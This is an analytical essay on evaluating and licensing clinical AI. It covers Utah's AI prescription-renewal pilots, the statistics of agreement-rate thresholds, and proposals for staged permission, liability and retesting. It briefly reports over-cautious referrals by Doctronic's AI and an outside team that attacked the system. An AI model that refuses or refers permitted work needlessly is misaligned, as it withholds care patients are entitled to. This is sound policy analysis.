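The proposal calls these measures benchmarks but doesn't set a level for any of them. It promises "clinical equivalency" with traditional care without specifying how good traditional care is. Agreement rates of 80% and 99% would therefore both be consistent with the text. Some of the measures also have little to do with safety. The approval rate goes up if the AI approves more requests, even unsafe ones, and a dangerous renewal that reaches the pharmacy counts as a technical success.

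Even the meaning of the number 250 is uncertain. The agreement specifies 250 patients, but MedBound Times' *Utah Becomes First State to Launch AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) both describe 250 reviews for each group of medicines. Doctronic's list has at least nine classes of medicine. If those are the groups, the first phase covers at least 2,250 renewals. If the number applies to the whole pilot, 250 patients provide little more than one case per medicine.

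For the second phase, the agreement requires physicians to review all 1,000 patients' renewals, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases.

### Legion's passing score

The state's agreement with Legion Health is narrower and includes numerical thresholds. Legion's AI renews psychiatric maintenance medicines, such as common antidepressants, but not benzodiazepines or antipsychotics. It must pass the patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

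According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the pharmacy gets the prescription, and the agreement rate must be over 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the pharmacy gets the prescription, and the rate must be over 99%. They then review a random sample each month.

Over 98% of 250 allows four disagreements, because five would make exactly 98%. Over 99% of 1,000 allows nine. Luck plays a part in whether a system stays within those limits. If q is the chance of a disagreement on any one request, and requests are independent, the chance of exactly k disagreements in n requests is

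C(n, k) × qᵏ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of n. Adding up the results for k = 0 to 4 gives the chance of passing the first stage, and adding them up for k = 0 to 9 gives the chance for the second.

| True agreement rate | Passes the first 250 | Passes the next 1,000 | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 44% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
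| 99% | 89% | 46% | 41% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% | 96% |

Together, the two stages are strict enough to fail more than half of the systems whose true rate of agreement with physicians is 99%. But the first stage, when physicians can still stop a bad renewal, is the weaker test. A system with a true rate of 97% has about a one in eight chance of passing it. Physicians would then disagree with about 30 of the system's next 1,000 decisions, and would find out after the prescriptions had gone to the pharmacy. Reviewing more requests in advance would take more of the physicians' time but expose fewer patients to bad renewals.

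A high agreement rate may also be easy to reach if nearly all requests are routine. Suppose one request in 100 ought to go to a doctor. A program that renewed everything without reading the patient's answers would wrongly renew every request that should have gone to a doctor, but it would still agree with careful physicians 99% of the time and have the same 89% chance of passing the first stage.

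### Doctronic's first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months of Doctronic's pilot. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and overall the first or second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

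The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician. Physicians thought 69% of these referrals were right and 31% were overly cautious. For every 1,000 cases, these percentages give the following counts.

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First physician wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither physician approved | 22 |
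| Pass to a physician | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

These results yield four agreement rates. The first physician agreed with 91% of renewals, but with only 85% of all the AI's decisions (655 + 193 = 848 per 1,000). Counting approval by either physician raises these figures to 97% and 89%. According to Nonalgorithmic, the company has said publicly that its results show 97% agreement with human doctors, the highest of the four rates. None of them would meet Legion's 98% threshold. A board that sets an agreement rate therefore has to specify which decisions count and whose opinion settles a disagreement.

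The number of cases also matters, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If physicians had reviewed 250 recommended renewals, the 95% confidence interval around 91% would run from about 87% to 94%.

In October, the radio station KUER published later figures obtained by the Utah Investigative Journalism Project. They show 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600, or about a quarter. That is hard to reconcile with a recommendation rate of 72%, unless many patients dropped out or failed the identity checks before the AI made a decision. If so, the agreement rate describes only the easier requests that reached a decision.

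The pilot was still in its first phase about seven months after the announcement, so these results come from a period when physicians had to approve every renewal. They aren't evidence about how well the AI works without that check.

### How often doctors agree with each other

Doctronic's second physician reviewed only the cases in which the first had wanted more information. This procedure can raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician might have questioned some of the renewals that the first approved.

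The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The published percentages allow a rough check. Suppose that a second physician who saw all the recommended renewals would also have approved 91% of them. Since at least one of the two approved 97%, the share that both would have approved is

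91% + 91% − 97% = 85%

Neither physician would have approved the remaining 3%, so the two would have agreed with each other on 88% of renewals, close to the 91% the state reported for the AI. The 88% is an estimate, because the second physicians saw only the disputed cases and may have known what the first had asked for.

That makes Legion's threshold look odd. If doctors agree with one another 88% of the time, a competent doctor in the AI's place would disagree with the reviewer in about 30 of 250 cases, but the limit is four. An AI could pass only if its cases were much clearer or its reviewers accepted most of what it recommended. Psychiatric renewals with so many exclusions may well be clearer. But a reviewer who sees the AI's decision first may go along with it, as the judges in the experiment by Clauser, Mee and colleagues went along with false data. Physicians should therefore record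 their own decision from the same information before they see the AI's.

The physicians who produced the May results worked for Doctronic. They may have judged every case honestly, but their employer's product moves to the next phase sooner if they agree with it. The state has started an independent evaluation and an outside check of the data the company reported. Outside physicians need to decide a sample of the cases again, because confirming that the figures match the company's records wouldn't show whether the original judgments were biased.

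Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a Utah draft bill of November 24 under which human review is "meaningful" only if a licensed provider evaluates the particular decision before it reaches the patient. Checking a sample doesn't count, and neither does a review by a clinician with too many cases or too little time. By that definition, only the first phase of each agreement includes meaningful review.

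### What an agreement rate says about harm

An agreement rate counts a needless referral and a dangerous renewal equally. Suppose an AI sends five patients to a doctor unnecessarily in its first 250 requests and makes no other mistakes. It scores exactly 98.0% and fails Legion's first stage. Another AI would pass with 98.4% if its only mistakes in 250 requests were renewing a medicine for four patients who were having severe side effects.

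Separate limits for the two errors, the remedy proposed in the previous sections, would work here too, and some of the data already exist. Doctronic has to report its agreement rates separately for approved and refused requests. It also sends the state an analysis of each disagreement, graded on a published scale of medical risk. After about three months, all the reported disagreements were graded from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. These grades are more useful than an agreement rate alone, although the company assigned them.

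Doctronic's co-chief executive Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines in response to the overly cautious decisions. The state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it wasn't rushing to reduce it. If the system were judged by a single agreement rate, which ignores the direction of errors, the company would benefit from making the change at once, because needless referrals are the larger group of disagreements. If the change turned 60 of the 87 needless referrals per 1,000 cases into correct renewals but also allowed ten more unsafe renewals, the agreement rate would rise by five percentage points.

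Physicians can also agree with a renewal that later harms the patient. A bleed caused by a blood thinner may happen weeks after the review, and the patient may go to a hospital where the staff have never heard of Doctronic. The agreement requires the company to report only harm "of which Participant becomes aware", so a lack of reports is weak evidence that no harm occurred. Even if someone followed up all 250 patients and found none harmed, the harm rate could still be as high as 1.2% under the 3 ÷ n rule, or 1,200 harmful renewals in every 100,000.

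A better test would add staged requests to the real ones. Testers could write 150 in which the program should involve a doctor, such as one from a patient on a blood thinner who mentions black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. As with the health line's emergency calls, 150 without a miss would put the miss rate below 2%. A program that renewed everything would fail. The company should also contact real patients about a month after each renewal, and the state should check hospital records for patients the company can't reach.

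Staged requests would also show how the AI responds to people who try to mislead it. An outside team that attacked Doctronic's system found potential weaknesses. The state concluded that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and prevent the AI from supplying controlled substances.

### The medical board objects

Most of these questions came up too late for the state's doctors to influence the agreement. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on April 20 that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called on the state to suspend the program immediately.

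The board argued that every refill requires a clinical decision. A doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or check that the medicine still works, and patients who renew without that assessment may spend years on outdated treatment. This harm would hardly show up in an agreement rate, because each renewal can look reasonable by itself. Doctronic's agreement limits how many times a patient can renew before seeing a clinician, but it leaves the limit for each medicine to the "accepted standard of care".

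The state refused the next day. It replied that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every renewal, that medical specialists had vetted the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot if Doctronic missed its safety benchmarks. It also pointed out that the board is only advisory, and invited the board to help review the results and future proposals.

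The reply is persuasive about the first phase, in which a doctor can stop any renewal. It doesn't settle whether the AI should ever move beyond that phase, which was the board's real worry. The promise to act on missed benchmarks also means little if the benchmarks have no set passing levels.

### What should the AI know about the patient?

Critics of the pilot also objected that the AI doesn't have the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a pharmacy has filled, but not a recent blood test or a new diagnosis of kidney disease. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, considered three options. Doctronic could require patients to supply a record or have a free video visit with a clinician before renewal, recommend these steps and record why patients declined, or carry on as before.

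The office chose the second, arguing mainly that human prescribers often lack the full record too. Doctors who cover for a colleague may approve a queue of refills with little review, telehealth companies renew medicines for patients they have never met, and Utah lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill from their own records. The office also cited an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule would exclude many of the people who might benefit most.

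The board and the office disagree about the comparison group. The board compared the AI with a doctor who reassesses the patient each time, and the office compared it with the care patients actually get. The office's comparison is fair if the alternative is a hurried refill, but nobody had measured how safe those refills are. The memorandum acknowledges that national data on how closely clinicians review renewals are limited. It also acknowledges that pharmacists and emergency doctors can see or talk to the patient in person, and that a missing record matters most in long-term treatment.

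Measuring the baseline would be straightforward. Independent physicians could review a few hundred ordinary renewals from Utah clinics alongside the AI's, without knowing which were which. If they found unsafe decisions in 3% of the clinics' renewals and 1% of the AI's, the board would have a much weaker case for stopping the pilot.

Second, the office argued that Doctronic's list already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum called for current laboratory results before some renewals of blood thinners and a blood test soon after the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It also recommended removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list.

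Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly raised concerns about these medicines. Their concerns show why a hazard list has to come before the test. A first phase of 250 patients and 190 medicines might have included no patients on flecainide, in which case the agreement rate would have been the same whether or not the drug was on the list.

The memorandum also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot.

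### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026, Utah approved its first pilot in which an AI issues initial prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Nolla Health, the company running the pilot, treats mild to moderate acne. According to TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026), a customer scans their face with an app and fills in a medical history. The AI then rates the severity of the acne and chooses from eight approved topical medicines.

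Physicians review the first 100 prescriptions before the pharmacy gets them. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends the prescriptions and physicians review them afterwards in weekly batches. After that, a physician reviews at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

A first prescription is harder than a renewal because the AI has to identify the condition and can't rely on a doctor's earlier decision. Yet physicians check only 100 cases in advance, compared with 250 for Doctronic and Legion. If they found no errors in those 100 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 500 error-free cases, that upper limit would fall to 0.6%.

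The smaller number is defensible if the errors are mild. Nolla's chief executive says the eight medicines' only side effects are dryness and irritation of the skin where the patient applies them. But if the AI mistakes another skin disease for acne, the patient may go without the right treatment for months.

Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is stronger than Doctronic's in some respects. It prohibits Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm caused by the AI's decisions, and it provides for statistical validation by outside auditors the office has vetted. Those auditors should test the AI on faces with conditions that resemble acne, because the first 100 people who sign up for an acne app may include hardly anyone with such a condition.

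## Granting permission in stages and retesting

Nursing boards rely on supervised practice, licence renewal and discipline to catch some of the people the examination should have failed. AI systems need equivalent safeguards. An AI that passes should at first work only while people check its decisions, as in Utah's pilots, and gain more freedom only if its results on real cases are good.

### Three stages for the triage service

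If the triage service has passed its written test and its test calls, the board could let it take real calls in three stages.

| Stage | Calls | Human check | Closest equivalent for a new nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 4,000 | A nurse listens and must approve each decision before the caller hears it | Working beside an experienced colleague |
| 2 | Next 20,000 | A nurse reviews each decision within an hour and can ring the caller back | Working alone while a colleague checks the notes |
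| 3 | All later calls | Nurses review a sample each month, and the board checks hospital records | Working under a licence that needs renewal |

The move to stage 2 is the riskiest, because wrong decisions start to reach callers, and an hour's delay is dangerous for someone having a heart attack. The service should advance only if its results are good enough, not automatically after 4,000 calls.

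The health line's standard allows one missed emergency per 1,000 calls, or four in stage 1, but the actual count could be a few higher or lower by chance. The board could let the service advance if it misses no more than four, make it repeat the stage if it misses five to eight, and stop it at the ninth. The table gives the chance of each result if misses are independent and the nurses catch every one.

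| True misses per 1,000 calls | Advances | Repeats the stage | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 63% | 35% | 2% |
| 2 | 10% | 49% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 15% | 84% |

The board should publish these limits before the first call, because after a ninth miss somebody will always have an explanation for it.

In stage 3, a random sample of calls would reveal little about missed emergencies. The line takes about 8,300 calls a month, and a random sample of 5% of them would include about 21 emergencies. If the service were missing 5% of emergencies, well above its limit of 2%, the sample would contain one miss on average, and none in about one month in three. Nurses should therefore concentrate on calls where a miss is most likely, such as those from people with chest pain whom the service told to stay at home.

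Hospital records can cover far more callers. A service exactly at its limit would miss about 8 emergencies a month, and one that misses 5% would miss about 21. If the records were complete and the board suspended any service with 18 misses in a month, the service at its limit would have about a 3% chance of suspension in a year, while the worse one would reach 18 in three months out of four. Real records are slow, and they are incomplete because some callers go to a hospital outside the area and a few die at home, so the board may need to suspend at fewer than 18 recorded misses.

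Suspension can mean a return to stage 1 instead of a complete shutdown. But if a critical error recurs when testers repeat the call, the service should stop at once. Either way, nurses have to take the calls back, so keeping enough nurses to do so should be a condition of the permission.

### Four proposals for licensing clinical AI

Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) argue in *Software as a Medical Practitioner* that the existing rules for medical devices don't suit general-purpose models. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools under those rules, mostly for narrow tasks, but one language model can do many different tasks. They propose that, after the "AI national board examinations", each system go through a supervised pilot in approved health systems, which Penn LDI's summary calls an "AI residency". Each hospital would then decide which of the licensed functions the system may perform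 there. A licensing board could put a system on probation, require a software fix or suspend its licence, and would keep a public database of disciplined models.

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye replied in the same journal with *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They called the proposal a clever thought experiment that left critical details open. They thought some central regulator would still have to check each model for potential harm before anyone used it, though Bressman and colleagues do keep a role for the FDA before release. Rittenberg and colleagues also asked who would be liable for errors, and whether anyone could build boards with the expertise to judge AI as medical boards judge doctors. The last question is the hardest to answer in a written proposal, because medical boards have more than a century of experience, but only in judging people.

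Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific proposal in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI providing primary care in a rural clinic would first have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. The licence would cover a defined role in that setting, such as taking histories and recommending next steps, and would need renewal every one or two years.

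The American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework for AI agents in healthcare in October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that it rests on four questions about what an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for it. The framework uses "licensure" to mean permission to perform a defined clinical function, "not licensure to practice medicine", as quoted in Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026). In November, the AMA adopted a policy that rules out licensing AI as a physician.

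The fourth proposal, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), is a model bill for state legislatures from the Cicero Institute, a group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. The bill would create a new kind of healthcare provider, a company that delivers care through AI. The most independent AI services could diagnose and prescribe without a human checking each case.

| Proposal | What gets permission | Evidence | Who is liable |
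|---|---|---|---|
| Bressman and colleagues | An AI system, for listed functions | Tests of each competency, then a supervised pilot | The clinician and institution at first, then the developer as the AI works more independently |
| Bergman and co-authors | One model in one setting | Examination scores at or above the human median, then reviewed cases | The institution that uses it carries part of the responsibility |
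| AMA | A function of an AI system | Evidence before use and continued good performance | Each party, for what it can control |
| Cicero Institute | A company | A provisional period, then "human benchmarks" | The company, with a cap on some damages at first |

Bressman's and Bergman's groups both want a national body to judge competence, while the Cicero bill leaves that to a state official. A national body would prevent developers from seeking a licence in the state with the lowest standard. The Cicero bill makes that strategy easier, because a state must normally recognise another state's full licence unless it finds that state's rules materially less protective.

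Only Bergman's proposal includes a passing score. The score is norm-referenced and stricter than the passing score for people, since about half of human test-takers fall below the median and many of them become good doctors. But AI systems do better on written examinations than their work with patients would suggest, so the supervised period has to provide most of the evidence. For that period, Bergman asks only for "adequate performance" and gives no number.

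The AMA's approach of authorising a function matches what a test can show. If the triage service passes, the board has evidence that it can sort adult callers, but not that it can treat them. The AMA and Cicero Institute approaches differ less in practice than in name, because the Cicero bill limits each service to the uses the company has validated. Licensing a company also gives patients someone to sue.

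The AMA and Bressman's group both come close to a sensible rule on liability. In stage 1 of the triage service's permission, a nurse can stop a bad decision, so it is fair to hold her employer partly responsible. In stage 3, she may never hear the call, so the developer should bear most of the responsibility. The Cicero bill instead caps damages for pain and suffering and similar losses during the provisional period, when people know least about the system. It also requires malpractice insurance, with $3 million in total cover as an example, though the amount must reflect the number of patients. If an unsafe triage service caused 600 extra missed emergencies in a year, $3 million would come to $5,000 for each.

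### Which humans does the model bill mean?

Under the Cicero bill, every company starts with a provisional licence. The August 2026 version sets a minimum of two years, but a company can apply to finish early. It gets a full licence when the state official decides that its performance "meets or exceeds human benchmarks", though that clause doesn't specify which humans.

A later clause comes closer, requiring benchmarks that match or exceed the performance of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same or a similar specialty. Like Britain's standard of the careful and competent driver, this one is described in words and presumably excludes people who are exhausted or careless. But courts use this kind of standard to judge one action at a time. They can decide whether a prudent nurse would have told a particular caller to stay at home without working out how often prudent nurses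 miss emergencies.

An official who needs a rate could therefore choose 98%, the share of emergencies that the health line's careful and competent nurse recognises, or argue that the average nurse is prudent enough and choose 96%. The lower rate would mean 100 more missed emergencies a year. The official would also have to decide whether the "same or similar specialty" means triage nurses, family doctors or emergency doctors, and whether to assume they have their usual software.

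Other versions are no more precise. The January version of the Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act* (2026) makes a full licence depend on "published safety benchmarks" and uses the same prudent provider standard. A bill in the Iowa Legislature and the American Legislative Exchange Council's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft the council has posted but not adopted, do the same. None of the four sets an error rate, a margin or a minimum number of cases. All four allow but don't require benchmarks to include separate rates for missed problems and false alarms, so an official could accept a single accuracy figure. Nonalgorithmic's account of the September version mentions only the prudent provider standard.

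A legislature can't write a sensible error rate for every specialty into law, so it is reasonable to let an official set the numbers. The law could still require the official to name the comparison group, set a separate limit for each kind of error and choose the number of cases in advance.

The August version also removed a useful intermediate step. The January version let the regulator issue a restricted full licence that kept a limit on patient numbers or a requirement for physician review. The August version allows such restrictions only during the provisional period, unless the regulator imposes them as discipline. A service proven only under physician review would have to stay provisional or go straight to an unrestricted licence.

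### A licence by default and a vote that works one way

The Cicero bill gives the official 30 days to check whether an application is complete and then 90 days to decide, or 120 if the company's plans need a research ethics review. If the official misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence once it swears that it meets the minimum requirements for insurance, safety and reporting. That licence lasts 90 days or until the official decides, whichever comes first.

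The proposal is meant to stop officials from blocking an application by ignoring it. That is a real risk, but the remedy exposes patients to harm when officials delay. In 90 days, the invented health line takes about 25,000 calls. In that time, the unsafe service that misses 800 emergencies a year would miss about 150 more than the nurses would. A safer default would be automatic permission for stage 1 only, with a nurse approving every decision.

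The two-thirds rule limits the official's power to tighten standards. Any rule or benchmark that materially restricts these services, or creates a new barrier to entering the market, needs approval from two-thirds of an advisory board. The official must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy. The governor appoints the board's nine members, and six must agree, so any four can block a restriction. Four seats go to people with expertise in areas such as health technology and AI, and the bill itself doesn't bar employees of AI companies from holding those seats.

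Under the rule, the official needs six votes to introduce a stricter benchmark that keeps companies out, but none to relax it. The demand for evidence is also a problem, because the proposed restriction may itself be the test that would reveal the risk.

The Cicero Institute defends all this mainly as a way to improve access to care. In its summary, the institute cites struggling rural hospitals and patients who wait months for a specialist, and argues that people already use health apps that nobody licenses or insures. It also wants to prevent doctors from using safety rules to protect their market. Licensing boards have done this before, as the Utah hair braider found, and the AMA's members would lose work to a successful AI. In June, the AMA adopted a policy that AI should assist and not decide autonomously, which protects both patients and doctors' jobs.

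Azra Bihorac, the physician who writes Nonalgorithmic, replies that the damages cap, the two-thirds rule and the insurance requirements serve the economic interests of AI companies. The Cicero Institute's own *Unleashing Clinical AI* supports her, because it promises investors legal certainty and a way to market without years of waiting for federal clearance. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, which favours free markets, had the opposite objection, that the Idaho bill would create an entirely new licensing system with extensive powers. Neither the Idaho bill nor the Iowa one passed.

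The access argument is strongest for patients who have no clinician, and the bill makes an exception for them. With a physician's referral, a company may treat patients who live in an area short of health workers or can't see a clinician in time, regardless of the state's limits on its location or number of patients. The Iowa bill goes further by overriding "any restrictions" on the licence. Read literally, that includes a requirement for physician review, so some of the sickest patients could get the least supervised care. If no local clinician can review the cases, one elsewhere could do it by telephone or video.

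### What should trigger a new test

A nurse can keep her licence for decades without retaking the examination because she changes slowly, but a developer can replace nearly everything in an AI service overnight and keep its name. The triage service's role description already limits the service to the version that passed, and "version" should include its instructions, speech-to-text software and underlying model. If the developer rents that model from another company, the contract must guarantee that the model stays the same until the board has tested a replacement.

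The Cicero bill requires companies to store a copy of each version of a system for two years so that investigators can replay a decision. But the August version of the bill exempts third-party models that the company can't access, and gives general-purpose language models as an example. For many services, that would exempt the part that makes the decisions. The bill also doesn't expressly require a new test after an update, and relies mainly on an annual performance report that the company submits.

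For the triage service, the board could use rules like these:

| What happens | What the board requires |
|---|---|
| The developer replaces the underlying model | The whole test, then stage 1 again |
| The developer changes the instructions or the questions | A comparison with the old version, then test calls on every hazard the change might affect |
| The service takes on new callers, such as children | A new role description and hazard list, and a test with those callers |
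| The service reaches a stopping limit | Stage 1 again, and the whole test after the developer has fixed the fault |
| A year passes without any of these | A smaller set of new test calls |

The comparison can take little work. Testers run both versions on the same few thousand recorded calls, and nurses review only those on which the decisions differ. Since an AI can make different decisions on the same call, testers should first run the old version twice to see how many differences are normal. This method doesn't work if the new version asks different questions, because the recordings won't contain answers to them. The testers then need actors again.

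Frequent updates also give a developer many chances to pass by luck. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and the developer submits one every month, the chance that at least one passes within a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Nursing candidates who fail the NCLEX normally have to wait at least 45 days before trying again. For an AI, the board should also require the developer to explain what has changed, use new cases each time and publish the number of attempts.

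### Changes approved in advance

Medical device regulators have dealt with updates for years. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has also let the FDA approve some future changes together with the device, under a predetermined change control plan.

In its plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, states the result each must achieve, and assesses the risks. It can then make those changes without another application if it follows the plan and the tests succeed. Other significant changes still need a review.

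A board could approve such a plan for the triage service's speech software. If the developer wanted to train it on more regional accents, the plan could require that it mishear no more symptoms than before in any group of callers. This approach doesn't suit replacing the underlying model, because nobody can describe in advance how the service's decisions will change. The board should also keep the test cases itself, since the developer would otherwise be assessing its own software.

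### Should the bar rise as AI improves?

Suppose that in three years a new service misses 25 emergencies a year, while the licensed one still misses 100. Keeping the old service would mean 75 more missed emergencies a year. A board doesn't take away a nurse's licence when a better nurse graduates, but the need to protect a nurse's livelihood doesn't apply to software.

However, a passing score tied to the best available system would be norm-referenced. The leading developer could disqualify its rivals by releasing an update, and every health line might end up with the same system and the same faults. A health line can also buy the better of two licensed services.

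The proposals differ on which benchmarks a system must meet when it is retested. Bressman and colleagues want every system to take updated benchmarks each year. Bergman's median changes with each new group of medical graduates and could fall as well as rise. The Cicero bill holds a company to the benchmarks "established at licensure", which could protect an outdated service indefinitely. The Iowa bill uses the benchmarks in force at the previous licensing. If a renewal counts as licensing, existing services would have to meet a higher bar one renewal after it was introduced. That seems fair, since developers need time to adapt and callers shouldn't lose a service suddenly.

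A better approach is to base the passing score on the care that callers would otherwise get, and to measure that care again every three years, as often as NCSBN reviews its own standard. If nurses get better software and miss fewer emergencies, the AI has to improve too.

The weakness of this approach is that the AI may make the nurses worse. Bressman warned Penn LDI that clinicians may lose skills, or never acquire them, once AI does the work. If the service takes most of the calls, the remaining nurses get less practice, and a new baseline might show even careful nurses missing 4% of emergencies instead of 2%. Lowering the standard to match would let the AI pass while missing more emergencies, because it had helped weaken the nurses' skills. The board should therefore keep the original 2% as the limit and change it only to make it stricter. If too few nurses remain to measure a new baseline,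 the board could tighten the limit when independent tests show that another service available to health lines misses clearly fewer emergencies without sending many more callers to hospital needlessly.
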